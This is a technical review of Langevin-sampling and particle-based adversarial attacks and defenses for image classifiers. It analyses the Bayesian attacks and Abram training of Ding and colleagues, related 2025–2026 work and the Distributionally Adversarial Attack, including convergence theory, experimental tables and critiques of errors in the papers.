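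In two or more dimensions, the signed drift may not be the gradient of any function. Take L = δ₁δ₂, whose gradient is (δ₂, δ₁). Where δ₁ is positive, the signed drift pushes right just above the δ₁ axis and left just below it. A particle can therefore go right along the upper side and return along the lower side, moving with the drift in both directions. This couldn't happen if the drift were the gradient of a function, because the function would have to increase all the way round a closed loop. The flows no longer cancel as they did for the Gibbs distribution, and the long-run distribution generally has no simple formula.

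The linear loss is an exception. There the signed sampler draws from a density proportional to exp((2α/s²)·Σ sign(gᵢ)δᵢ), which tilts every pixel value equally, including those with almost no influence on the loss. If all the gradient entries have the same size |g|, this is a true Gibbs distribution with inverse temperature 2α/(s²|g|). The temperature is then proportional to |g|, so the attack is about as concentrated on a flat loss as on a steep one. This is useful to an attacker, but it means that no single γ describes the attack across images.

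(The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Sato, Takeda and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence error analysis of reflected gradient Langevin dynamics for non-convex constrained optimization*, add or subtract a fixed amount at random, and Robey's training algorithm DALE uses Laplace noise.)

### One step on a confidently classified image

The raw gradient causes the most trouble on images the model classifies confidently. Let the margin m be the true label's score minus the best wrong label's score. If the other wrong labels have negligible probability, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) and its gradient is −(1−p)∇m, where p is the probability of the true label. At p = 0.9999, the margin is 9.2 and the loss gradient is 10,000 times smaller than ∇m.

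Suppose every entry of ∇m has size 0.1 throughout the ball of radius ε = 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image. A PGD step with α = 2/255 lowers the margin by 3,072 × 0.1 × 2/255, or 2.4. Four steps from δ = 0 lower it by 9.6 and flip the label.

Ding and colleagues set h = ε in most of their training runs. With that step size and γ = 1,000, the drift in a Langevin step moves each pixel value by about 0.0000003, because the gradient entries have size 0.00001. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.0079, which is a quarter of ε and 25,000 times the drift. The ratio is smaller along the gradient direction, where the drifts of all 3,072 values add up and most of the noise cancels, but the noise in one step is still about 450 times the drift. The drift in one step lowers the margin by only 0.0001.

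Larger steps don't make the attack effective, because they also increase the noise. Once s is much larger than ε, projection sends nearly every pixel value to a random end of its range. Setting s = ε as a rough upper limit gives h = γε²/2, and the drift in one step, as a fraction of ε, is then γ|g|ε/2. This is a/2, where a = γ|g|ε determines how strongly a linear loss concentrates the Gibbs distribution. Here a is about 0.0003. So the sampler is working correctly, and the Gibbs distribution near x is itself almost uniform noise at this temperature.

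The attacker can raise γ until the noise is negligible, but the drift is still tiny at first. With h = ε and no noise, a run from δ = 0 needs about 10,000 steps to bring the margin to zero, while PGD needs four. Nearly all of those steps come early, because the gradient grows roughly tenfold each time the margin falls by 2.3. Dividing the gradient by its length would make the run faster, but it changes the distribution, as taking the sign does.

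### Errors in a short run

Even with a well-chosen γ, the last point of a short run follows a different distribution from the target.

The attack's result depends on where the run began. Without drift, a pixel value needs about (2ε/s)² steps to wander across its range, which is 63 steps with the noise in the example and 63,000 with the smaller noise given by the preprint's formula. With the smaller noise, ten steps typically move a pixel value by 2.5% of ε, so on a confidently classified image the attack returns a perturbation close to its random starting point.

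When the Gibbs distribution is close to uniform, a uniformly drawn starting point is already nearly a correct draw, so this error is hard to see. It becomes visible when the distribution has several separate peaks. If the loss dips by 0.1 between two peaks, then at γ = 1,000 the density in the dip is e^(−100) times the density at the peaks, and in practice a run will never cross. Mądry and colleagues found such dips between the end points of PGD runs, though the depth varies by model. Short runs then visit each peak in proportion to how many starting points lead to it, whereas the Gibbs distribution weights each peak by its height and width.

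Longer runs do not remove the error from the step size. Consider a peak inside the ball where the loss falls off as kδ²/2. Ignoring the boundary, each step multiplies δ by 1 − hk and adds noise of variance 2h/γ. The variance of δ settles at

1/(γk) × 1/(1 − hk/2)

The correct variance is 1/(γk). At step size h = 1/k the draws have twice this variance, so their loss falls short of the maximum by twice as much on average. As h approaches 2/k the variance grows without limit. In *Resolving the Mixing Time of the Langevin Algorithm to its Stationary Distribution*, Altschuler and Talwar (2022) also give 2/k, with k as the largest curvature anywhere, as the step size beyond which the algorithm's long-run distribution is a meaningless approximation.

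Projection adds its own error. Every step that would leave the ball ends exactly on the boundary, which has zero probability under the Gibbs distribution, although the region close to it may have plenty. On the ℓ∞ ball with a nearly uniform target, about 16% of the pixel values are exactly −ε or ε in the long run when s is a quarter of ε, and about 92% are when s is ten times ε. These values have random signs, so they make the perturbation larger without making it much more harmful.

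Sato and colleagues replace projection with reflection, which moves a point at distance r outside the set to a point at distance r inside. This stops points from piling up on the boundary and gives a better error bound, because some of the error terms before and after the reflection cancel. Mane and Boukardagha instead add a penalty that pushes points outside the set back towards it. Their samples can still lie slightly outside, so an attacker would have to project the final perturbation to keep it within ε.

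### What the convergence theorems cover

Bubeck and colleagues gave the first guarantee for projected Langevin sampling. It requires a log-concave density, which here means a loss that is concave in δ. Even a linear classifier fails this condition, since its cross-entropy loss is convex in the input. For a uniform target, where the gradient is zero, they prove that on the order of R⁶n⁷ steps are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy. Here n is the dimension and R is the radius of a ball containing the set, scaled so that a ball of radius 1 fits inside. For the cube of CIFAR-10 perturbations, n is 3,072 and R is √n, so the bound is about 10^35 steps, although this uniform distribution can be sampled exactly by drawing 3,072 random numbers.

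That bound gives a sufficient number of steps, and the number needed may be far smaller. In the authors' preliminary experiments, the method did at least as well as hit-and-run, a random walk with a proven bound of order n⁴. For other concave losses, the bound contains the twelfth power of the largest of three terms, which are n and two terms proportional to γ. At low temperatures, the bound therefore grows as γ¹².

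Altschuler and Talwar found a much smaller number of steps for an easier problem, reaching the algorithm's own biased long-run distribution. For concave losses, this takes D²γ/h steps, up to a constant factor, where D is the diameter of the set. The dimension affects this number only through D and through how small h must be to control the bias. The CIFAR-10 cube has D = 3.5, so γ = 1,000 and h = ε give about 390,000 steps. This estimate covers the worst convex set of that diameter, and a cube with a nearly linear loss needs fewer steps because its pixel values move independently.

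For losses that are not concave, Lamperski proves that after T steps the 1-Wasserstein distance to the Gibbs distribution is at most a constant times T^(−1/4)·√(log T). This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The result holds for any bounded convex set with nonzero volume, including cubes. But halving this bound takes at least 16 times as many steps, and the constant grows linearly with the dimension and exponentially with D²ℓγ, where ℓ bounds how fast the gradient changes.

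The fast regime, which has no exponential factor, requires D²ℓγ < 8, or ℓγ < 0.66 on the CIFAR-10 cube. If ℓ = 1 and γ = 1,000, the exponential factor in the general bound is about 10^3,900. Many image classifiers have no finite ℓ because they use the ReLU function max(0, z), whose slope jumps at zero.

Sato and colleagues improve how the number of steps depends on accuracy. They aim for a low average loss along the run (an attack would aim for a high one), and the number of steps grows as n³/(λ³η³) for a target error of η. Here λ is the spectral gap, which determines how quickly the effect of the starting point fades in the continuous-time process. Both the loss and the boundary must be five times differentiable, which excludes cubes and ReLU networks. They write that how λ depends on temperature is an open problem. Without a boundary, λ shrinks exponentially in γ, and γ has to grow with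 the dimension n. If λ shrinks the same way inside a ball, the time to get close to the maximum grows exponentially with n.

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers more target distributions and faster sampling dynamics. Mane and Boukardagha prove that their penalty method converges, but in this setting their proof would require a strongly concave loss. *Accelerating Constrained Sampling* (2025) studies an added sideways drift that speeds up convergence without changing the long-run distribution. *Sharp hypocoercive convergence estimates for underdamped Langevin dynamics with specular reflection* (2026) studies dynamics in which δ also has a velocity, as in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

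Tu and colleagues drop the requirement that the loss be differentiable, which would allow ReLU networks. Their simplest algorithm uses no gradient and adds noise in proportion to exp(−γL/2), so δ moves quickly where the loss is low and slowly where it is high. They prove that the number of steps grows as the fourth power of the inverse accuracy, but don't claim that this number is independent of dimension. Their experiments are on small statistical problems. On an image classifier at γ = 1,000, a difference of 1 in loss would change the size of the noise by a factor of e^500, so the algorithm would hardly work without changes.

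None of these results covers an attack of 10 to 100 steps on a neural network, because the loss is not concave, the gradient is often not continuous, and the number of steps is far below what the general bounds require. A hundred steps may still come close to the Gibbs distribution if the ball is small, the loss is nearly linear and γ is moderate. But as Altschuler and Talwar point out, a sample's error can't in general be estimated from the sample itself, so the attacker can't tell from the output whether the run came close. Starting several runs from very different points and comparing their average losses can expose a failure, though agreement doesn't rule one out. Until a run has converged, the attack's strength depends on h, the noise and the number of steps as well as on γ, so two attacks with the same stated temperature can behave differently.

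## The Bayesian sample and mean attacks of Ding, Jin, Latz and Liu

In *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding and colleagues use projected Langevin sampling to build two attacks and a training method. The preprint appeared in July 2024 and the journal version in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025. The attacker samples perturbations, and the defender trains an ordinary network by minimising a loss.

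In Ye and Zhu's earlier Bayesian adversarial learning (2018), both the attacker and the defender are Bayesian. Their algorithm alternates between drawing a perturbed dataset given the model's parameters and drawing parameters given the perturbed dataset. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua prove in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) that no joint distribution has both these conditional distributions, so the algorithm does not sample from a valid posterior. Ding's group avoids this problem because their defender minimises a well-defined quantity, the average loss under the Gibbs distribution.

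### The two attacks

Both attacks follow the same path through the ε-ball and differ only in what they return:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ₀ uniformly from the ball.
2. Repeat J times: δⱼ = Π( δⱼ₋₁ + h∇L(x+δⱼ₋₁, y) + s·w ), with fresh Gaussian noise w each time.
3. The sample attack returns x + δ_J, and the mean attack returns x + (δ₁ + … + δ_J)/J.

The noise size s should be √(2h/γ), but the journal version still has the preprint's √(2h)/γ. Each attack needs J gradients, the same as PGD with J steps.

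The mean attack averages points from a single run, so it takes no more computation than the sample attack. But neighbouring points on a path are close together, so J of them carry less information than J independent draws. Ding and colleagues justify the average by proving that the continuous-time process approaches the Gibbs distribution exponentially fast. They say they usually cannot quantify the constants in that result, so it does not establish how large J should be.

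### Abram and its covariance term

The training method is called Abram, short for Adversarial Bayesian Particle Sampler. For a single image, it aims to minimise

F(θ) = E_π[ L(x+δ, y) ]

Both L and the Gibbs distribution π depend on the model's parameters θ, because a change in the model also changes which perturbations the attacker favours. The gradient therefore has two terms:

∇F = E_π[∇_θL] + γ·Cov_π(L, ∇_θL)

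The first term is the average gradient over the attacker's draws. The second comes from differentiating π. The derivative of log π with respect to θ is γ(∇_θL − E_π[∇_θL]), and multiplying this by L and averaging gives γ times the covariance of L and ∇_θL. Neither term contains the constant Z(γ), so both can be estimated using only draws from π.

The two terms also combine into one weighted average:

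∇F = E_π[ (1 + γ(L − L̄))·∇_θL ]

Here L̄ is the average loss over the draws. Suppose the attacker has only two perturbations, with losses 2 and 1, and γ = 1. The Gibbs distribution gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so L̄ is 1.73 and the weights are 1.27 and 0.27. After multiplying each probability by its weight, the perturbation with loss 2 gets 93% of the total weight in the update, although the attacker uses it only 73% of the time. The covariance term therefore moves training partway towards the worst case.

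A perturbation whose loss is more than 1/γ below the average gets a negative weight. Training then raises the loss at that perturbation, which makes sense because the attacker becomes more likely to sample it instead of a more damaging one.

Exact sampling from π would require a long Langevin run after every change to θ. Abram instead keeps N perturbations, called particles, and moves them while it trains the model. In each round it picks a training image, moves every particle T steps, estimates the average gradient and the covariance from the particles, and updates θ once. The next round starts from the particles' last positions, even though the image is different.

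Ding and colleagues illustrate this on the one-dimensional loss (δ + θ)²/2 with ε = 1, where the best parameter is θ = 0. Using 50 particles instead of 3 makes the path of θ steadier. With 50 particles and γ = 10, θ converges to 0.

### The mini-batch version

Training with N particles per image would take a lot of computation. With N = 128, a batch of 128 images needs 16,384 particles. The mini-batch version uses one particle per image and computes the covariance across the whole batch. Ding and colleagues write that this stays close to the original dynamics only if the perturbations for different images are similar enough, though they think the method may work even when they aren't.

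The covariance term has a different effect here. In the original method it compares perturbations of the same image, but in the mini-batch version it compares images, some of which are simply harder than others. With the perturbations held fixed, the update goes downhill on

average loss + (γ/2)·variance of the loss across the batch

The weights are still 1 + γ(L − L̄), with L̄ now the batch average. If γ = 1 and the batch average is 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of −0.4, so the update lowers the model's confidence in a correct answer. The weighting is now closer to a penalty for doing much better on some images than on others, and no longer describes an attacker moving between perturbations.

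### What the theorems prove

The first theorem compares Abram with an idealised version that has infinitely many particles. In the ideal version, a smooth density replaces the cloud of particles, and θ responds to averages over that density. (Mathematicians call an equation whose coefficients depend on the distribution of its own solution a McKean–Vlasov equation.) The theorem sets γ = 1 and ε < 1, and assumes that the gradients do not change too abruptly. It then bounds the expected squared error in θ, plus a squared distance between the cloud and the density, by

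C·N^(−2/n)

for any fixed stretch of training time, where n is the number of pixel values and exceeds 4.

This rate is extremely slow for images. With n = 3,072, going from one particle to 128 lowers the bound by 0.3%, and halving the bound would take about 10^462 particles. For MNIST, with 784 pixel values, halving it would take about 10^118.

However, the bound may be far too pessimistic about θ. It requires the particles to resemble the whole density in all n dimensions, while the update to θ uses only two averages. With independent draws, the error of an average shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension, so 128 draws would reduce it to about 9% of the standard deviation. Abram's particles are not quite independent, since they all respond to the same θ, and the theorem does not establish the faster rate for them.

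The second theorem states that the ideal version converges exponentially fast to the minimiser of F, and that its density converges to the Gibbs distribution at that minimiser. This requires several further assumptions:

- **Strong convexity.** The loss must curve upwards in θ for every perturbation, and a similar condition must hold when the covariance term is included. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for deep learning.
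- **A flat boundary.** The loss must have zero slope in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the ball. Even a linear loss fails this condition, and so does any loss that is still rising where it meets the boundary. The zero-flow argument for reflected Langevin dynamics does not need the condition, so it probably reflects the method of proof.
- **Weak dependence on the attacker.** The update to θ must change little when the distribution of perturbations changes. This is where a small ball helps, because nearby perturbations produce similar gradients.

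The paper overstates how much a small ball helps. To derive the last condition, Ding and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance between two distributions on the ball by ε^n times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The correct factor is the diameter, 2ε. Two point masses at opposite ends of the ball have a total variation distance of 1 and a Wasserstein distance of 2ε, whatever the dimension. For ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, the printed factor is about 10^(−4,619) and the correct one is 0.063. A small enough ball still satisfies the condition, but ε must be much smaller than the printed bound implies.

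To build an example that meets the assumptions, they start from the loss ‖δ − θ‖², with θ confined to a bounded set and ε small. Even this loss fails the boundary condition, so they double the radius of the ball and flatten the loss near its edge.

The two theorems also don't combine into a guarantee for long training with a fixed number of particles. The constant C in the first grows exponentially with training time, while the second describes the long-time limit. Neither covers the discrete steps, the random choice of training images or the mini-batch version, which did best in the experiments.

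### The results

Ding and colleagues compare Abram with the FGSM training method of Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), which starts each FGSM step from a random point. They train every model for 30 passes through the data. The MNIST network has two convolution layers, and the CIFAR-10 network is a pre-activation ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design.

Abram trains with γ = 1, 128 particles and T = 10 steps. Its training ball is twice as large as the one used in the tests, with ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The test attacks use ε = 0.1 and 8/255. The MNIST figures are averages over three random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

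| Attack | MNIST: Abram | MNIST: mini-batch Abram | MNIST: FGSM-trained | CIFAR-10: mini-batch Abram | CIFAR-10: FGSM-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.41 | 99.28 | 99.44 | 65.35 | 55.61 |
| PGD | 78.24 | 95.86 | 98.85 | 11.22 | 43.65 |
| Auto-PGD | 78.18 | 95.86 | 98.84 | 11.15 | 43.70 |
| Wasserstein | 86.27 | 96.51 | 96.97 | 58.04 | 55.30 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 8.76 | 5.14 | 62.60 | 19.01 | 62.60 |
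| Sample attack | 92.43 | 99.29 | 99.44 | 62.52 | 55.83 |
| Mean attack | 92.42 | 99.28 | 99.44 | 63.72 | 55.81 |

The Wasserstein attack limits how far pixel brightness moves across the image, so its budget cannot be compared with the ε of the other attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and, in its usual form, has no fixed ε. This may be why it succeeds so often against the MNIST models.

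One of the Carlini–Wagner figures is almost certainly wrong. The FGSM-trained model scores 62.60 ± 0.02 in both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tables, although the datasets and networks are different. On CIFAR-10, this is seven points above the same model's accuracy without an attack. The figure is the same in the preprint and the journal version. It seems most likely to have been copied from the MNIST table by mistake, and the CIFAR-10 figure should not count as evidence of robustness.

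Under PGD attack, mini-batch Abram comes within three points of FGSM training on MNIST but is 32 points behind on CIFAR-10. The original version of Abram does much worse than the mini-batch version on MNIST, even without an attack. Ding and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, because all 128 particles belong to one image, so each update resembles training with a batch of one. The original version also takes far more computation. One pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images requires about 77 million gradients for the particles, compared with 600,000 for the mini-batch version and 60,000 for the FGSM steps. Ding and colleagues did not run the original version on CIFAR-10.

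Mini-batch Abram beats FGSM training on CIFAR-10 by 6.7 points under the Bayesian sample attack and 7.9 under the mean attack. But it leads by 9.7 points without any attack, so the Bayesian attacks narrow the gap. The FGSM-trained model is also a weak baseline for clean accuracy, at 55.61%. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues reaches 82.00%.

Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram can prevent certain attacks, especially Bayesian ones, but is "overall not as strong as classical optimisation-based heuristics". The comparison with classical heuristics is well supported, but the claim that Abram prevents certain attacks is doubtful, because the Bayesian attacks do no harm to the FGSM-trained models either.

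### Why the sampled attacks do so little damage

On MNIST, the sample and mean attacks change accuracy by at most 0.02 points. On CIFAR-10, the sample attack lowers mini-batch Abram's accuracy by 2.8 points and the mean attack by 1.6, while PGD lowers it by 54. The printed algorithm may explain why the two attacks have so little effect, but this is an inference, since the paper gives γ for the attacks and omits the step size h and the number of steps J.

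The MNIST attacks use γ = 1,000. If h = ε, as in most of the training runs, the printed noise formula gives a standard deviation of 0.00045, less than half a per cent of ε, so the attack is almost plain gradient ascent from a random starting point. It uses the raw gradient, which nearly vanishes on confidently classified images. A network with over 99% accuracy is probably confident about most digits, so the attack returns little more than its random starting point.

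Correcting the noise formula would not make the attack work, because the Gibbs distribution around such images is itself close to uniform at γ = 1,000.

For CIFAR-10 the two versions of the paper disagree about the temperature. The preprint gives γ = 0.001 and the journal version gives γ = 1,000, with identical results. The two settings describe very different attacks, again assuming that h = ε:

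- **At γ = 0.001**, the printed noise is about 8,000 times ε, and the correct formula would still make it about 250 times ε. Each step throws nearly every pixel value to a random end of its range. The sample attack is then random noise of ±8/255, and the mean attack averages J such patterns, which makes the noise smaller by a factor of √J.
- **At γ = 1,000**, the printed noise is below 1% of ε. If the gradient entries have size 0.01, each step moves a pixel value by 1% of ε in the harmful direction. Ten steps would achieve about a tenth of FGSM's gain on a linear loss.

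We can't tell from the results which setting produced them. The mean attack does a little more than half as much damage to mini-batch Abram as the sample attack. Steady gradient steps would produce this pattern, because the average point on a straight path is about half as far from the start as the last point. Averaging should weaken random noise more than that, unless J was only two or three. But both attacks raise the accuracy of the FGSM-trained model by about 0.2 points, which random noise might do but steps up the gradient should not.

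The comparison with PGD does not isolate the effect of sampling, because PGD and the sample attack differ in whether they add noise, whether they take the sign of the gradient, and possibly in the number of steps. A fair test would run the same steps with and without noise, at several values of γ, and report the loss reached as well as the accuracy. It would also include uniform random noise as a control, to show whether the gradient steps add anything.

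Ding and colleagues report attacks only on the model used to craft the perturbations. They do not test transfer to other models, where the variety of sampled perturbations might compensate for their lower loss.

### Abram mostly trains on noise

Abram's weakness under PGD probably has a similar cause. Its training runs use γ = 1, where the printed noise formula is correct, but the noise is very large. In the mini-batch MNIST runs, h is 10ε, or 2, so each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, ten times ε. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is 0.35, or 5.6 times ε. Projection then sets about 92% of the MNIST pixel perturbations and 86% of the CIFAR-10 ones to exactly −ε or ε.

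The gradient hardly affects which end a value goes to. If its entries have size 0.01, the noise in each step is 100 times the drift on MNIST and about 560 times the drift on CIFAR-10. For a linear loss, the CIFAR-10 perturbations would on average raise the loss by roughly 0.1% as much as FGSM does. An exact sampler would do no better, because the Gibbs distribution at γ = 1 is almost uniform when gradients are this small.

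Abram therefore appears, in effect, to train on random noise of nearly the full size ε. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that training on ±ε noise does almost nothing against FGSM, and Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which random perturbations in training left worst-case robustness near zero. The drop to 11.22% under PGD on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern. The finding by Ding's group that a larger noise scale during training improved their results also fits, although they don't say which attacks it helped against.

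The 95.86% on MNIST does not show whether Abram's sampling or its covariance term contributed anything, because the experiments include neither an undefended network nor one trained on plain random noise. The attack, with ε = 0.1, is also much weaker than the usual MNIST test at 0.3.

### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Two later studies train against random attackers, and neither builds on or cites Abram. Both find more benefit from this training than Abram does, and their random perturbations seem to be more harmful.

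Zhang and colleagues also train on Langevin samples in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026). Their density rises with exp(c₂L), where c₂ plays the role of γ, and a Gaussian penalty on distance replaces the hard ball constraint. Each run starts from a uniformly random image. Because they choose the step size η and the noise σ separately, the effective inverse temperature is c₂·2η/σ², ignoring the clipping of large gradient entries.

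On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their model has an accuracy of 32.53% under PGD, about 13 points below the 45.80% of a PGD-trained model. Their model does better against random perturbations, withstanding 80.62% of them at the largest scale they test, 0.2, compared with 77.03% for the PGD-trained model. Clean accuracy is about the same, at 82.44% and 82.00%. Training on sampled perturbations can therefore give a network moderate resistance to PGD, though here it gives less than training on PGD's own perturbations.

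Zhang and colleagues weight examples in the opposite direction from Abram. Each perturbed image gets a weight proportional to exp(−βL), so images with a high loss count for less. They prove that with many perturbations of one image and β = c₂, these weights would exactly cancel the attack's bias towards high loss, and training would amount to training on Gaussian noise. In practice they use one perturbation per image and a small β, such as 0.001. At that value, a difference of 5 in loss changes the weight by only 0.5%, so training is close to an unweighted average over the samples.

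Their ablation is consistent with this. Removing the weights on the same network changes accuracy under PGD from 32.53% to 32.15%, and resistance to the largest random perturbations from 80.62% to 79.81%. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, that resistance falls by three points, which seems too much for such small differences in weight to explain. Variation between training runs could account for some of the drop.

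Arce and colleagues describe the attacker more generally, as any random process that turns a clean input into a perturbed one. One of their training methods takes a single PGD step and then adds Gaussian noise. The model is a Bayesian neural network, and half of each training batch stays clean. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, its accuracy under 50-step PGD is 67%, compared with 14% for the same kind of training without the added noise and 6% for an undefended network.

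This is a large gain from randomness, but the baseline is single-step training, which is already known to leave networks open to multi-step attacks. Arce and colleagues do not compare their method with multi-step PGD training. They also add the noise after a full attack step, so it varies a perturbation that is already harmful. In Abram, the noise is so large that the gradient has almost no influence on the perturbation.

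## Attacks that move a cloud of perturbations: the Distributionally Adversarial Attack

Langevin sampling relies on random noise to keep perturbations varied. An attacker can also keep them varied without noise by moving a set of points together and making them repel one another. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA; Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) uses such interacting particles, and for a time it led the public leaderboards for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each particle is a perturbed copy of a different test image, so DAA does not sample several perturbations of the same image.

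### The objective

PGD perturbs each image separately. Zheng and colleagues instead look for a distribution μ of perturbed images that stays within a set distance of the original distribution p and maximises

E_μ[L] + c·KL(μ‖p)

They take p to be proportional to exp(−L), so p favours images that the model classifies well. The divergence term, weighted by c, then rewards μ for moving away from them. But substituting this p into the objective gives

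(1+c)·E_μ[L] + c·E_μ[log μ] + constant

The term E_μ[log μ] is larger when μ is more concentrated, so maximising the objective as written rewards clustering the particles together. The Gibbs distribution comes from rewarding spread instead. Zheng and colleagues also argue that the objective has a unique solution because it is convex in μ, but a convex function can have several maxima.

Their algorithm does push particles apart, at least at short range, which fits the objective with the sign of E_μ[log μ] reversed. For many perturbations of one image, the maximiser of that objective would be the Gibbs distribution with γ = 1 + 1/c. Their best MNIST result used c = 1.1, which gives γ ≈ 1.9. At that γ, the Gibbs distribution for an image is usually close to uniform noise.

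### From a Wasserstein gradient flow to particles

A Wasserstein gradient flow reshapes a distribution by moving its probability around, always in the way that raises the objective fastest for a given amount of movement. Every point in the distribution gets a velocity. If the objective is just the average loss, the velocity is ∇L, and each point climbs the loss on its own. If the objective also rewards spread by subtracting E_μ[log μ]/γ, the velocity is

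∇L − (1/γ)·∇log μ

The added term moves probability from crowded regions to emptier ones. Multiplying the velocity by γμ gives γμ∇L − ∇μ, which is exactly the flow of a cloud of Langevin particles. Langevin sampling and particle methods differ only in how they approximate this flow. Langevin sampling spreads the particles by adding noise, while a particle method computes how each particle should spread from the positions of the others.

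A finite set of particles has no smooth density μ, so ∇log μ is undefined. The Lagrangian blob method avoids this problem with a kernel K(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/h), which is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Averaging −∇log μ(z′) over the distribution with weight K gives −∫K∇μ. If we ignore the boundary term, integration by parts turns this into the average of ∇_{z′}K, which we can compute from the particles' positions alone.

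Write zᵢ for the perturbed image xᵢ+δᵢ and M for the number of particles. The blob version of DAA is

δᵢ ← Π( δᵢ + α·sign( ∇L(zᵢ) + (c/M)·Σⱼ K(zᵢ, zⱼ)·[ ∇L(zⱼ) + (2/h)(zᵢ − zⱼ) ] ) )

PGD uses only ∇L(zᵢ). DAA adds the loss gradients of similar images and a term along zᵢ − zⱼ that pushes particle i away from particle j. With c = 0 or M = 1, the update reduces to PGD.

The other version, based on a discrete gradient flow, breaks the flow into a series of small optimisation problems. Each one maximises the objective minus a penalty for the squared Wasserstein distance from the previous distribution. After several approximations, the step becomes

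δᵢ ← Π( δᵢ + α·sign( ∇L(zᵢ) − b·Σⱼ (dᵢⱼ/λ − 1)·exp(−dᵢⱼ/λ)·(zᵢ − zⱼ) ) )

Here dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between two particles, b sets the strength of the interaction, and λ sets its range. Particles repel each other when dᵢⱼ is below λ and attract each other when it is above λ. This version does not share loss gradients between images.

### How this differs from restarting PGD

PGD restarts also produce a cloud of points, but they all perturb the same image and none affects the others. Different restarts can give very similar results. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, measured this on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Different restarts ended an average of 1.15 apart in the input, but the model's scores differed by only 0.57, and the loss gradients at those points had a cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means the same direction). Making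 the restarts repel each other might therefore help.

DAA lacks this kind of repulsion. Projection keeps each particle near its own image, so zᵢ − zⱼ is mostly the fixed difference between two original images. The repulsion therefore pushes each image further in the directions in which it already differs from the others in the batch. For restarts, Zheng and colleagues rerun the whole attack from new random points, and the runs don't interact.

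The result for an image also depends on which other images share its batch. Zheng and colleagues use batches of 100 to 200 images because the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. They reshuffle the test set several times during the attack.

### The experiments

Zheng and colleagues attacked three networks that had been through PGD adversarial training. Mądry's group supplied the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and Zheng and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent under attacks on the cross-entropy loss, with the same number of steps and starts for every attack in a row:

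| Dataset and ε | Steps × starts | PGD | Momentum PGD | DAA, blob | DAA, discrete flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 200 × 50 | 89.49 | 89.29 | 88.79 | 88.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 100 × 10 | 68.54 | 69.72 | 65.70 | 66.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 × 1 | 45.09 | 45.86 | 44.98 | 45.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 100 × 1 | 14.59 | 17.73 | 14.43 | 14.52 |

With restarts, the blob version beats PGD by 2.8 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.7 on MNIST. Its lead is larger in a single run, at 3.9 points on Fashion-MNIST and about 2 on MNIST, so restarts find some of the adversarial examples that a single PGD run misses. On Fashion-MNIST, one DAA run (67.6%) is stronger than ten PGD runs.

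On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead is 0.11 points, or 11 of the 10,000 test images. It disappears when both attacks use a loss based on the difference between the scores, with PGD at 46.27% and blob DAA at 46.30%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are too complex for the particles to represent the data distribution well.

They also report that 50 steps of DAA at 2/255 cut an ImageNet network's accuracy to 16.43%, compared with about 70% for FGSM from a random start. But FGSM takes only one step, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the interaction.

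### The leaderboards and later rankings

Mądry's group ran a public contest for attacks on each of its two networks. On MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), DAA took first place in August 2018 by lowering the network's accuracy to 88.79%, compared with 89.62% for 100-step PGD with 50 restarts. It beat the previous best, a gradient attack on the difference between two scores, by six images (88.85%). The published version of the paper, from 2019, gives 88.56%, which MadryLab lists as the result of merging runs with several hyperparameter settings. A later adaptive version reached 88.06% and was third when the contest closed in 2022, behind entries at 88.04% and 88.00%.

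DAA led MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), reducing the model's accuracy to 44.71% with ten restarts. Zheng also submitted 20-step PGD with ten restarts, which reduced accuracy to 45.21%. The half-point gap may be partly due to the number of steps, which the paper does not give for the DAA run. In the paper's own tests, a single 100-step PGD run reduced accuracy to 45.09%.

Attacks without interacting particles soon did better. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found that the usual PGD settings were suboptimal on every dataset and model they tried. With a tuned optimiser, step size and loss, ordinary PGD reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21%. Their MultiTargeted attack, which aims at each wrong label in turn, reduced accuracy to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10.

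Tashiro and colleagues changed only how PGD starts. Before each run, they pick a random direction in the space of the model's scores and take a few steps that move the scores that way. These results used very different amounts of computation, as the MNIST figures show:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with diversified starts | 840 | 90.06 |
| PGD, run by Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 | 89.49 |
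| DAA, blob | 10,000 | 88.79 |
| MultiTargeted | 1,800,000 | 88.36 |
| Tuned PGD | 1,800,000 | 88.21 |
| Tuned PGD with diversified starts | 1,050,000 | 88.13 |

DAA was efficient on MNIST, since the attacks that beat it here took at least 100 times as many steps. On CIFAR-10, however, diversified starts beat DAA's leaderboard entry with only 440 steps per image, bringing accuracy down to 44.32%.

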